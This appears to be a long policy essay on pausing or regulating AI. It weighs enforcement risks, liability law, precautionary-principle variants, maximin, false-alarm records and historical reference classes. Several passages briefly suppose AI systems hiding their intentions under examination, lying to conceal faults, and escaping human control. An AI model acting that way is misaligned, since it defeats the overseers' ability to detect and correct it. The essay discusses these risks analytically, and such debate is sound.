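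*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that AI can be a small exception. If AI can replace human labour, simple growth models predict that it will raise economic growth at least tenfold and account for nearly all later improvement in living standards. Stopping it now would then resemble stopping electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most of the others were about to depend on it. Other technologies never depended on nuclear power in this way, so the fact that growth continued despite its decline is little reassurance about stopping AI.

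A commenter replied that even if AI stopped getting smarter at its 2027 level, companies would spend years adapting it to robots and other uses, and growth would still exceed 5% a year. The essay's author was very sceptical, partly because limits on computer chips would slow robotics too. The comparison with electricity also only works if AI is far more important than almost anything before it, which makes it harder to justify treating AI according to the ordinary record of new technologies.

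### Enforcing a pause and ending it

Enforcing a worldwide pause would require powers that Hanson calls "scary huge". Belrose fears that a world government able to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Barnett makes this argument in the most detail in his essay for the 2023 debate.

He began with the incentive to cheat. Governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate tax havens because a country that refuses to cooperate gains so much. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more. Cheating would also become cheaper every year. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban on chip-making made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices could return to their original level within about a decade.

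Better algorithms would shorten that time. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition was halving every nine months. If that rate held for AI generally, and hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, the elevenfold increase would give only about two years' delay. To prevent algorithms from improving, governments would have to police small experiments and the exchange of ideas as well as large data centres. Barnett thought that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state.

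The calculation assumes that progress continues at its old rate during a ban, which is unlikely. If AI research became illegal, much of the money and talent would leave. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start with them instead of watching everybody. Governments have also kept human cloning and the editing of human embryos rare for decades without anything like a police state, though neither was expected to make a country rich.

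A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that governments and their citizens would almost certainly give up a pause rather than submit to such a regime. If so, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to end in tyranny. Barnett agreed that one could read his argument as being about feasibility rather than danger. A collapse would also do harm. Belrose expects a pause that covers only some countries to push research towards less careful ones and to make relations between countries inside and outside the pause hostile.

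How much the risk of tyranny should count depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably fear a world police state more. That position is much harder to defend at Scott Alexander's estimate of 20%, unless a police state is also quite likely. Barnett said he would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he wanted strong evidence of that first, and as of 2023 he did not think anyone had provided it.

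The other worry is that a pause might never end. Hanson says we have not seen a committee hold up a change until it seems good and then let it through, because committees have typically kept blocking. History is more mixed than that. Scientists who agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) soon resumed them, and a 2014 US moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. But a moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which began in 1958, became a treaty in 1963 that is still in force. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of the country's phase-out.

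Barnett expected an AI pause to turn out like Germany's. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, and a main fear is that a system would hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades if governments demanded it before lifting the pause. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

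That is a good reason to be careful about the terms of a pause. A law that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it is less likely to become permanent than one that lasts until someone proves that AI is safe, although the German example shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee the law will end. None of these arguments is a reason against a laboratory holding back its own model.

### Leaving AI to the courts

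Governments can also restrain AI through ordinary legislation. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor, argues that they usually should not. He thinks courts can handle most harms from AI with existing general law, such as the law of negligence, fraud and defective products. He would let innovation proceed "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm".

Dickinson's historical argument is that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then write laws that age badly. In 1901 Minnesota started requiring licences for elevator operators in cities of more than 50,000 people. A more serious example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in the 1980s to deal with a fairly narrow problem. By 2021 the US government was interpreting it so broadly that using a pseudonym on Facebook could have been a crime, as the Supreme Court noted when it rejected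 that interpretation. Dickinson gives three reasons to expect more of this with AI: legislators can't know enough about a technology that is changing so fast, the largest companies will shape the rules, and agencies are very slow to update them.

To show that general law can cope, he cites the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can cover this seemingly new kind of case because it has never required the defendant to have composed the words personally. A company can be liable if the false statement came from a defective design, or if it learns of the statement and keeps publishing it.

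Fault can be harder to establish in accidents with self-driving vehicles, because nobody may be able to work out which part of the system failed. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), if an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, a court can presume that the defendant was careless and require the defendant to show otherwise. Under Dickinson's approach, then, a developer doesn't have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, but if somebody gets hurt, the developer may have to prove that it took proper care.

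Not everyone who favours permissionless innovation would agree with this. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* recommends expanding the legal immunity that protects online companies from liability for what their users do. Dickinson criticises the main American statute of that kind, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, because it gives online companies a special rule. A default of letting companies proceed can either make them pay for the damage or excuse them, and the choice greatly affects how careful they will be.

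Even a company that is liable for all the damage it causes can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it will go ahead for any profit above that. If the accident kills everyone, no one will be left to enforce the liability.

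Lawsuits are a sensible remedy for a mayor with a damaged reputation, because a court can compensate him. They become less adequate as the possible damage grows beyond what a company could pay. Barnett was sympathetic to requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance, which would help with accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. But that requirement would be a new law written for one technology, which Dickinson wants legislatures to avoid.

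## The presumption in favour of caution

Under permissionless innovation, courts and regulators deal with a harm after it appears. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that the harm is real. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as part of the response to acid rain and North Sea pollution, and governments have since written it into many environmental agreements. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts the number of definitions at more than twenty. The mildest only rule out lack of proof as a reason for doing nothing, while the strictest would stop almost any new technology.

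### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle does not specify who has the burden of proof. Because the measures have to be cost-effective, someone still has to estimate what they would cost and achieve.

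In 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and signed a stronger version. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious or irreversible ones, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Brent Blackwelder, the president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, went further in testimony to the US Senate in 2002, when he called for governments to prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto notes that, taken literally, this is a higher standard of proof than a criminal court requires.

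Most people who want to reverse the burden of proof would accept less than certainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the usual idea is that developers should have to show safety up to some threshold. This requirement also gives developers a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if everyone presumes the products are safe. That matters for AI because a laboratory has far better access to its unreleased models than any outsider.

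The weak version is a reply to people who would wait for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe. Its critics call it trivial, arguing that no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Thierer requires critics of AI to prove a risk instead of hypothesising it, which may come fairly close to demanding certainty, depending on what he would accept as proof. Amodei and Belrose could both accept the weak version and still disagree about whether a slowdown is a cost-effective measure.

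*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes beyond the weak version. It proposes conservative limits now instead of a pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities. But it also asks world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which they wouldn't need to do if the strong version settled the matter.

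### Sunstein's objection, applied to a pause

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". In the cases people care about, strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

Suppose a government applies Blackwelder's rule to AI. Nobody can show that the next frontier model will do no serious damage, so the government must stop the training run. But the same rule applies to the pause, which might delay medical treatments, move research to less careful developers, or lead to the police state that Barnett feared. Nobody can rule out these harms, so the government must not pause either. Licensing would probably carry some of both sets of risks and fail the same test.

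Some defenders answer that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defends precaution but rejects this reply, because a government that enacts a regulation is also acting.

Others would ignore any harm that falls below a minimum standard of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution meet that standard. This is a serious problem for the precautionary argument for an AI pause. There is decent evidence that delays to useful drugs kill people, while the claim that AI could kill everyone depends heavily on arguments and forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. A standard strict enough to exclude the harms of a pause would probably exclude the catastrophe too.

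So Sunstein's objection succeeds against any rule that forbids every option with a serious possible harm, but it doesn't show that pausing and continuing are equally dangerous. A pause that delays medical progress by a few months and a training run that might kill everybody both fail Blackwelder's test, yet most people would want to know which is worse.

### Choosing the option with the best worst case

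One way to compare options is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the better outcome of each option has a 99% chance, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9. Following the rule therefore gives up more than half the expected value to avoid a 1% chance of ending up one unit worse off.

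The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
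- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI most clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since human extinction is unacceptable on almost anyone's values. It also meets the condition about realism reasonably well, now that more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have said they see a real risk of losing control. Sceptics who consider the danger improbable can still accept that it is realistic in this sense, unless they dismiss it as science fiction.

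People disagree about whether anyone knows the probabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival countries deciding whether to pause, uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human control. It puts the typical median forecast for extinction at about 5%. These figures come from asking experts about an event that has never happened, so they are unreliable, but 15% is perhaps still a better guess than 0.001%. Anyone who trusts the 15% has little need for maximin, because a risk that large can justify a lot of caution in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

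The condition about gains, that we care little about them, is the hardest for AI to meet. If AI could multiply economic growth and cure major diseases, almost everyone should care a good deal about those gains. A pause postpones them instead of cancelling them, so the condition is easier to meet for a six-month pause than for one that might never end. But even a six-month delay may matter a great deal to a patient who is dying now.

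Gardiner's rule also requires the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable outcome, and an AI pause may not. If Scott Alexander was right about the dangers facing a world without advanced AI, the worst case under a permanent ban is also unacceptable.

A temporary pause could also fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented an example about a dying lake that closely fits this possibility. People can add a chemical that will harm the animals that drink from the lake, but they don't know whether it will save the lake or whether the lake would recover anyway. If we relabel Hansson's numbers for AI, a pause is a loss of 5 and a catastrophe is a loss of 12.

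| | Pause prevents catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| No pause | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours not pausing, because the worst outcome is −17 with a pause and −12 without one. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares the most that each option could fall short of the best choice in the same column. Pausing could fall short by at most 5 and not pausing by at most 7, so this rule favours the pause. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the right interpretation of the precautionary principle. Maximin's result looks odd here, because it rules out a pause that might prevent the catastrophe on the basis of the one column in which nothing can prevent it.

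Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly every decision rule favours a measure that has minor drawbacks and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe. Such cases therefore don't show which rule to follow when a measure has major drawbacks or might not work, as is true of most disputed proposals for slowing AI.

Sunstein himself now defends a limited use of maximin. Under what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators who face a catastrophic risk and can't assign probabilities to it might do best to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though conventional cost-benefit analysis may then support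 preventing them anyway.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* includes AI only as a potential example. A Lawfare article more confidently describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, and argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But that follows only if the regulation doesn't create another risk of similar size, and Belrose and Barnett fear that a pause would create one.

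The case for precaution may not depend on probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better foundation is to give extra weight to worse outcomes, even when people can assign sharp probabilities to them. It would then matter less whether experts' estimates of AI risk are real probabilities. But somebody would have to decide how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, and reasonable people will differ about that.

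### Consistent and proportionate precautions

Steel's own repair starts with the three parts of any precaution that people can adjust: the standard of evidence, the level of harm and the protective measure. He adds two constraints. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a measure must not also condemn it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the measures that pass this test.

The rule "if an activity could possibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, ban it" can't justify a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because enforcing the ban could possibly lead to permanent tyranny, so the rule would forbid that too. A revised rule could require some scientific evidence of the catastrophe. If there is some evidence that advanced AI could escape human control, but only speculation that a treaty on the largest data centres would produce a tyranny, the revised rule supports the treaty without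 also forbidding it. If the evidence for the two dangers is equally good, the revised rule can't justify the treaty, and the treaty's supporters have to look for a measure with smaller side effects.

This improves on the strong version because it makes people compare the evidence against AI with the evidence against the pause. The efficiency requirement would also favour limiting the largest training runs over banning all AI research, if both achieved the same level of safety.

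Hansen and Tickner describe a successful compromise of this kind in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have replaced a cancer risk with a risk of often fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its former level, and the meat stayed safe from botulism.

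Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) argue in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* that the side effects of precautions are often avoidable. In many of their cases, regulators could have anticipated the new risk and looked for a safer alternative. But it is much harder to work out how strong an AI precaution needs to be, because nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to escape human control nearly as reliably as inspectors could measure the carcinogens in bacon.

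### Permit, wait or restrict

Kim Kaivanto, of Lancaster University, tries to reconcile the precautionary principle with its main rival in European policy, the "innovation principle". An industry group has promoted the innovation principle since 2013, and it holds that EU institutions should fully assess how their proposals affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both amount to considering how bad a mistake would be. The strong forms conflict because each rules out trading some value against anything else.

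His model has a regulator who must judge from imperfect evidence whether an innovation is harmful. The regulator can wrongly restrict something harmless or wrongly permit something harmful. The key quantity is the ratio of the expected costs of these two mistakes:

*R* = (probability it is harmless × cost of wrongly restricting it) ÷ (probability it is harmful × cost of wrongly permitting it).

Each cost is measured against the correct decision in the same situation. If *R* is very small, the regulator should restrict at once, because hardly any test result would justify permission. If *R* is very large, the regulator should permit at once. For values in between, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

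How extreme *R* has to be depends on how well the available tests distinguish harmful products from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this with *d′*, the gap between the average results for the two groups divided by the spread of results within each. If harmless products average zero and the spread is one, the best cutoff for restricting a product is

ln(*R*)/*d′* + *d′*/2.

The table shows what this implies if the regulator acts at once whenever the evidence has at most a 1% chance of changing the decision. The 1% figure is invented.

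| How well tests discriminate (*d′*) | Restrict at once if *R* is below | Permit at once if *R* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | about 770 |

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Wrongly permitting it would cause 1,000 units of harm, and wrongly restricting it would cause 10. *R* is then (0.95 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000), or 0.19. With tests of quality 1 the regulator should wait for the results, but with tests of quality 0.5 it should restrict the model at once. Bad tests therefore make the decision depend more on the estimates of harm and probability made before testing, which don't always favour caution.

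If people trust no evidence, the range for waiting disappears. Kaivanto expects the public to polarise in that case. Some people would demand a shutdown and others would demand no restrictions, depending on which mistake they think is worse. This plausibly describes part of the argument about AI.

The model also deals with Sunstein's objection, because it counts any harm from the restriction as a cost. If restricting the AI model would do a further 20 units of damage whether or not the AI model is dangerous, perhaps by helping a careless competitor, *R* rises to (0.95 × 30) ÷ (0.05 × 980), or about 0.58, and the regulator should now wait even with the worse tests. Kaivanto adds that the benefits of a measure that passes this stage must still exceed its costs.

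Regulatory sandboxes are his main example of waiting and monitoring. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product on a limited scale and for a limited time while the regulator watches. These limits keep the harm from a mistake small enough that the regulator can wait before deciding whether to ban or approve the product. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices.

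Kaivanto thinks foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, are poorly suited to sandboxes. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads medical scans, but not with a model that people may use for almost anything, including uses its developer never intended. The regulator therefore can't work out how much would be lost by wrongly permitting or restricting the model. Copies of the model can also spread across borders, and an AI assistant may be able to reach any system connected to the internet.

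But Kaivanto's own formula depends on the same missing costs. If a regulator can't estimate them for a sandbox, it can't calculate *R* for a pause in frontier training either. The model is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. Kaivanto accepts that in practice opposing interest groups would contest nearly every number in it.

### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Supporters of precaution have their own historical evidence. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) mostly cover hazards that governments were too slow to deal with. Every case in the first volume was a false negative, meaning that people had early warnings but took no preventive action. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable.

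Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale) that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner list all 88 cases in their chapter of the 2013 volume.

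| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died as a result of the campaign, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of danger, but officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long.

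Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but the four cases only weakly support this for decisions about whether to hold back a technology. Neither the vaccination campaign nor planting extra corn in 1971, in case a crop disease returned, restricted a technology. Saccharin only had to carry a warning label. Food irradiation is the only case in which regulators kept a useful technology off the market.

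The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 came from a few works by people who thought they had found exaggerated scares, and nobody knows how many unnecessary precautions those writers missed. The first volume of *Late lessons* contains only warnings that governments ignored. Because both lists were hand-picked, comparing them can't show whether unnecessary precautions or ignored warnings are more common.

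The result also depends on the 32 uncertain cases. Among the cases with a clear verdict, the risk was real in 28 and a false alarm in 4, or one in eight. If governments had regulated all the uncertain cases and half had eventually proved harmless, there would have been 20 false alarms out of 64, or nearly one in three.

Some of the risks that Hansen and colleagues classified as real may not be. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, which could make even a non-existent risk look real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that false positives are rare.

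Even a perfect classification would not show whether each precaution was worthwhile. Nuclear power doesn't count as a false positive because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers. Yet Jarvis and colleagues estimated the costs of Germany's phase-out and found it very hard to justify. Institut Molinari (2013) points out more generally that counting false positives omits the benefits consumers lose when a product disappears and the risks of whatever replaces it. The count of unregulated alarms also leaves out the harm they cause. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small study suggested a link with autism.

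Hansen and Tickner also argue that mistaken precautions do less lasting damage, because people can quickly discover that they have regulated too much. With swine flu, everyone could see that the epidemic had not arrived. A mistaken pause on more capable AI would be harder to recognise, because the models that might have proved safe would never be built and tested.

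## Whether past technology is the right comparison for AI

Both sides appeal to history. Hanson points to regions that suffered after blocking a change, while Hansen and Tickner point to warnings that governments ignored. Each record is useful for AI only if AI resembles the cases in it, and the choice of cases (the reference class) can reverse the default.

AI fits into several classes. It is a technology, and it looks like a general-purpose one, meaning one that changes most of the economy. Like weapons, it can help people attack each other. If it becomes better than humans at nearly everything, its arrival might also resemble that of a more capable species.

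| Class | Past cases | What happened | Default it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology | Ploughs, bicycles, vaccines | Most did more good than harm | Let AI proceed |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, the internet | Huge gains, with long and sometimes painful adjustment | Let AI proceed and help people adapt |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Governments restricted them and gave up little by doing so | Restrict AI |
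| More capable species | Humans spreading among other animals | Many of the other species died out | Don't build it without strong evidence of safety |

None of these cases closely matches AI. Developers train AI systems to be useful to people, for instance, whereas nobody designed humans to be useful to mammoths. But the table shows why the historical record alone isn't enough to choose a default.

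### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore wrote in July 2023 that people who favoured AI progress kept telling her that everyone thinks this time is different. She answered that "technology" is too varied a category to base predictions on, since it includes fire, ploughs, butterfly hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep people with diabetes alive. She calls treating them as one thing a bucket error. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who won't admit she misspelled a word because she wants to be a writer and thinks writers have to spell correctly.

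Elmore believes that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm, so she accepts the average that the adviser in the boardroom relied on. But she argues that technologies differ so much that the average is a poor guide to the next one.

Elmore also thinks people who celebrate technology's average record leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments restricted without holding the world back. The omission matters because technology built up its good record while governments restricted some of it, so the record can't show that things would have gone equally well without restrictions. It barely affects the average itself, since a few weapons are a tiny part of a list of thousands of technologies. The weapons example is less useful for estimating what people would lose under an AI ban, because a ban on nerve gas takes away almost nothing they want, while a ban on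 AI might prevent a great many medicines.

Some people told Elmore that the world has never ended before. She replied that it has ended for most species that ever lived, and that if the planet had been destroyed, nobody would be around to say so. Any generation that checks will find that humanity has survived so far, whether past risks were large or small.

### Whether a broad class is an error

One commenter on Elmore's essay defended the general rule that technological progress is good, as long as strong evidence can override it. The commenter compared it with "lying is bad", a rule most people follow without believing that every lie is wrong, because it is usually right and they often can't foresee the consequences of a lie. The commenter also suspected that most people are biased against new technology, and that this bias affects how they see AI.

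This is a fair defence of having a default, but Elmore's point still affects how easily evidence should override it. In the earlier example of proposed bans, a rough study had to find a benefit of 40 to justify a ban when past bans had similar results, but only 2.5 when their results varied widely. If technologies vary as much as Elmore thinks, moderately good evidence about AI should be enough to outweigh the average for past technologies.

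Another reader suggested that AI could have a 90% chance of producing an amazing world and still be too dangerous to build because of the other 10%. The commenter who had defended the rule agreed that the risk of extinction was far too high and supported careful regulation, but still denied that AI was an exception, because in the most probable scenario it might be the best technology ever. So the two hardly disagreed about AI, and the claim that technology usually turns out well can be true of AI without settling whether to build it.

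One commenter objected that narrow classes contain too few cases. Comparing AI with a self-replicating bioweapon leads to a grim conclusion, but one based on very few examples, and nobody yet has a human-level AI to test whether the comparison is right. The commenter therefore thought people had to use the broadest class, and gave the analogy of a patient who needs a bone marrow replacement. Perhaps 66% of patients die from the treatment, but all of them die without it, so the patient should accept.

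The analogy better supports Elmore's side. The 66% comes from patients who had this particular treatment. A doctor who instead used the larger class of all medical treatments would tell the patient that the danger was tiny. The patient is also certain to die without treatment, but it is far from clear that humanity is in a similar position without AI.

Small samples are still a problem. One reasonable way to handle them is BeerAdvocate's method, which adds ten imaginary average ratings to each beer's real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of all technologies turned out well but only one of the four most similar to AI did. Adding ten imaginary cases at the general average gives an estimate of (9.5 + 1) ÷ 14, or 75%, for technologies like AI.

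But ten imaginary cases may be the wrong number. The number should be high if different kinds of technology have similar records and low if their records differ a lot. With only two imaginary cases, the result is (1.9 + 1) ÷ 6, or about 48%. Elmore is in effect arguing for a low number, and the commenter who wanted the broadest class is arguing for a very high one. Historians could partly settle this by checking how much the records of medicines, vehicles, weapons and other technologies differ.

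### Hanson's list of differences

Hanson thinks most big changes were unprecedented in some respect, and he rejects outright some of the differences that people cite for AI. He doesn't think that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent, or that their effects are impossible to forecast. He would use insurance to deal with job losses and legal liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios.

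The remaining differences are that AIs may be smarter and more powerful than people, might lie, and may change society faster and in more places than earlier inventions did. They also have a different brain architecture and no DNA. Hanson doesn't see why any of these differences takes AI out of the class of big changes.

Hanson is right that novelty alone proves very little, but some of these differences matter much more than others. Past changes went well partly because people noticed what was going wrong and had time to fix it. A lack of DNA doesn't affect their ability to do this, but speed leaves them less time, and lying hides a system's faults, which makes it harder to correct. Someone who wants to take AI out of the class of ordinary technologies should therefore show that a difference interferes with whatever made the earlier cases go well. Those who want to keep it in that class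 must also address those particular differences, which Hanson's general point about novelty doesn't do.

Hanson prefers to think of AIs as our descendants. Developers train them on human writing, so he expects them to inherit human values, including some respect for their ancestors. He thinks we should indulge them as we usually indulge our descendants, and expect them to differ from us, disagree with us and win conflicts with us. He grants that they might kill us but says this is "hardly something to expect".

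Human children are a second reference class for AI, with billions of reassuring cases, since most people do not kill their parents. But children depend on their parents for years, and adults who protect the old know that they will be old themselves. Neither is true of an AI system. One commenter agreed that AIs would be our descendants but was more cautious, arguing that AIs might need some time to mature, just as we don't let children drive cars until they are mature enough to do so safely.

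### Electricity and the hunter-gatherers

Matthew Barnett's 2026 comparison of pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880 treats AI as a general-purpose technology. It addresses the losses from a pause but provides no evidence about how dangerous AI is. A commenter argued that the prospect of AI killing everyone makes the two cases very different, and that people should accept lower economic output if that notably reduces the chance of everyone dying.

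Barnett's other comparison does address the danger. He imagines a tribe of hunter-gatherers who see the arrival of agriculture as a threat to everything that matters. He thinks they were right in an important sense, because war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. Yet humanity continued, and Barnett is glad his ancestors made the trade. He thinks people who treat the end of the human species as the end of the world are making the tribe's mistake on a larger scale. He expects most future relationships, discoveries and joys to occur among digital people, whom he would count as part of the world.

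As a forecast, this comparison is much less comforting than the one to electricity. It likens AI to the arrival of a more productive and numerous people, which went very badly for many of those already there. Barnett predicts that humans and AIs will live together peacefully, and he suspects the transition will be less calamitous than the one to agriculture. But he needs other reasons for this, since the hunter-gatherers' history is evidence against a peaceful outcome.

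One commenter objected that the first farmers planted crops because they expected to eat them, and probably wouldn't have done so if they had known that farming would lead to their replacement. Another said that most hunter-gatherers never traded their way of life for farming, but kept it until farmers outnumbered and displaced them. Barnett replied that most people today aren't developing AI either. That is true, but it makes the analogy more worrying for those people.

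Human extinction also differs from the loss of a culture. Some humans lived to enjoy the benefits of farming, but after extinction there would be no humans left to enjoy anything. Barnett agrees that extinction would be very bad but denies that it would destroy all value in the universe. One of his critics thought that AIs that had killed everybody would not be worthy successors, even if they enjoyed their lives afterwards. No reference class can settle this disagreement, because Barnett and his critic could agree on every fact about the hunter-gatherers and still disagree about whether the outcome was acceptable. They differ on whose losses later gains can make up for.

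### AI as normal technology

The most developed case for treating AI like past technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay calls AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. The term includes technologies as major as electricity and the internet.

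They argue mainly from how technologies spread. After researchers create a new capability, companies still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. These steps take time even when the technology is excellent, which gives society a chance to adapt. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while launching a research organisation. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a better way to test drugs.

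Slow adoption helps much less against deliberate misuse. In the newsletter they named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They rely instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They also doubt that governments could control AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The core techniques of AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan say rivals can match the best models within months.

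Elmore's examples show that restricting a dangerous technology can be worthwhile. But AI could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and still be much harder to restrict, which is a problem for anyone who classes AI with weapons. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on them a modest measure that would not effectively keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

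The journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" he had seen about AI, and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepts its forecast that AI will affect jobs slowly. He is much more worried about safety, because new general-purpose technologies bring risks that people can't foresee from old patterns, and AI systems have developed abilities that their makers did not anticipate. He also takes seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI builds better AI.

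Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also allows for that possibility. He told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, though he was not worried about one. This is a condition for overriding his own default, and there is now some evidence about whether AI is approaching it.

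### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work and collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

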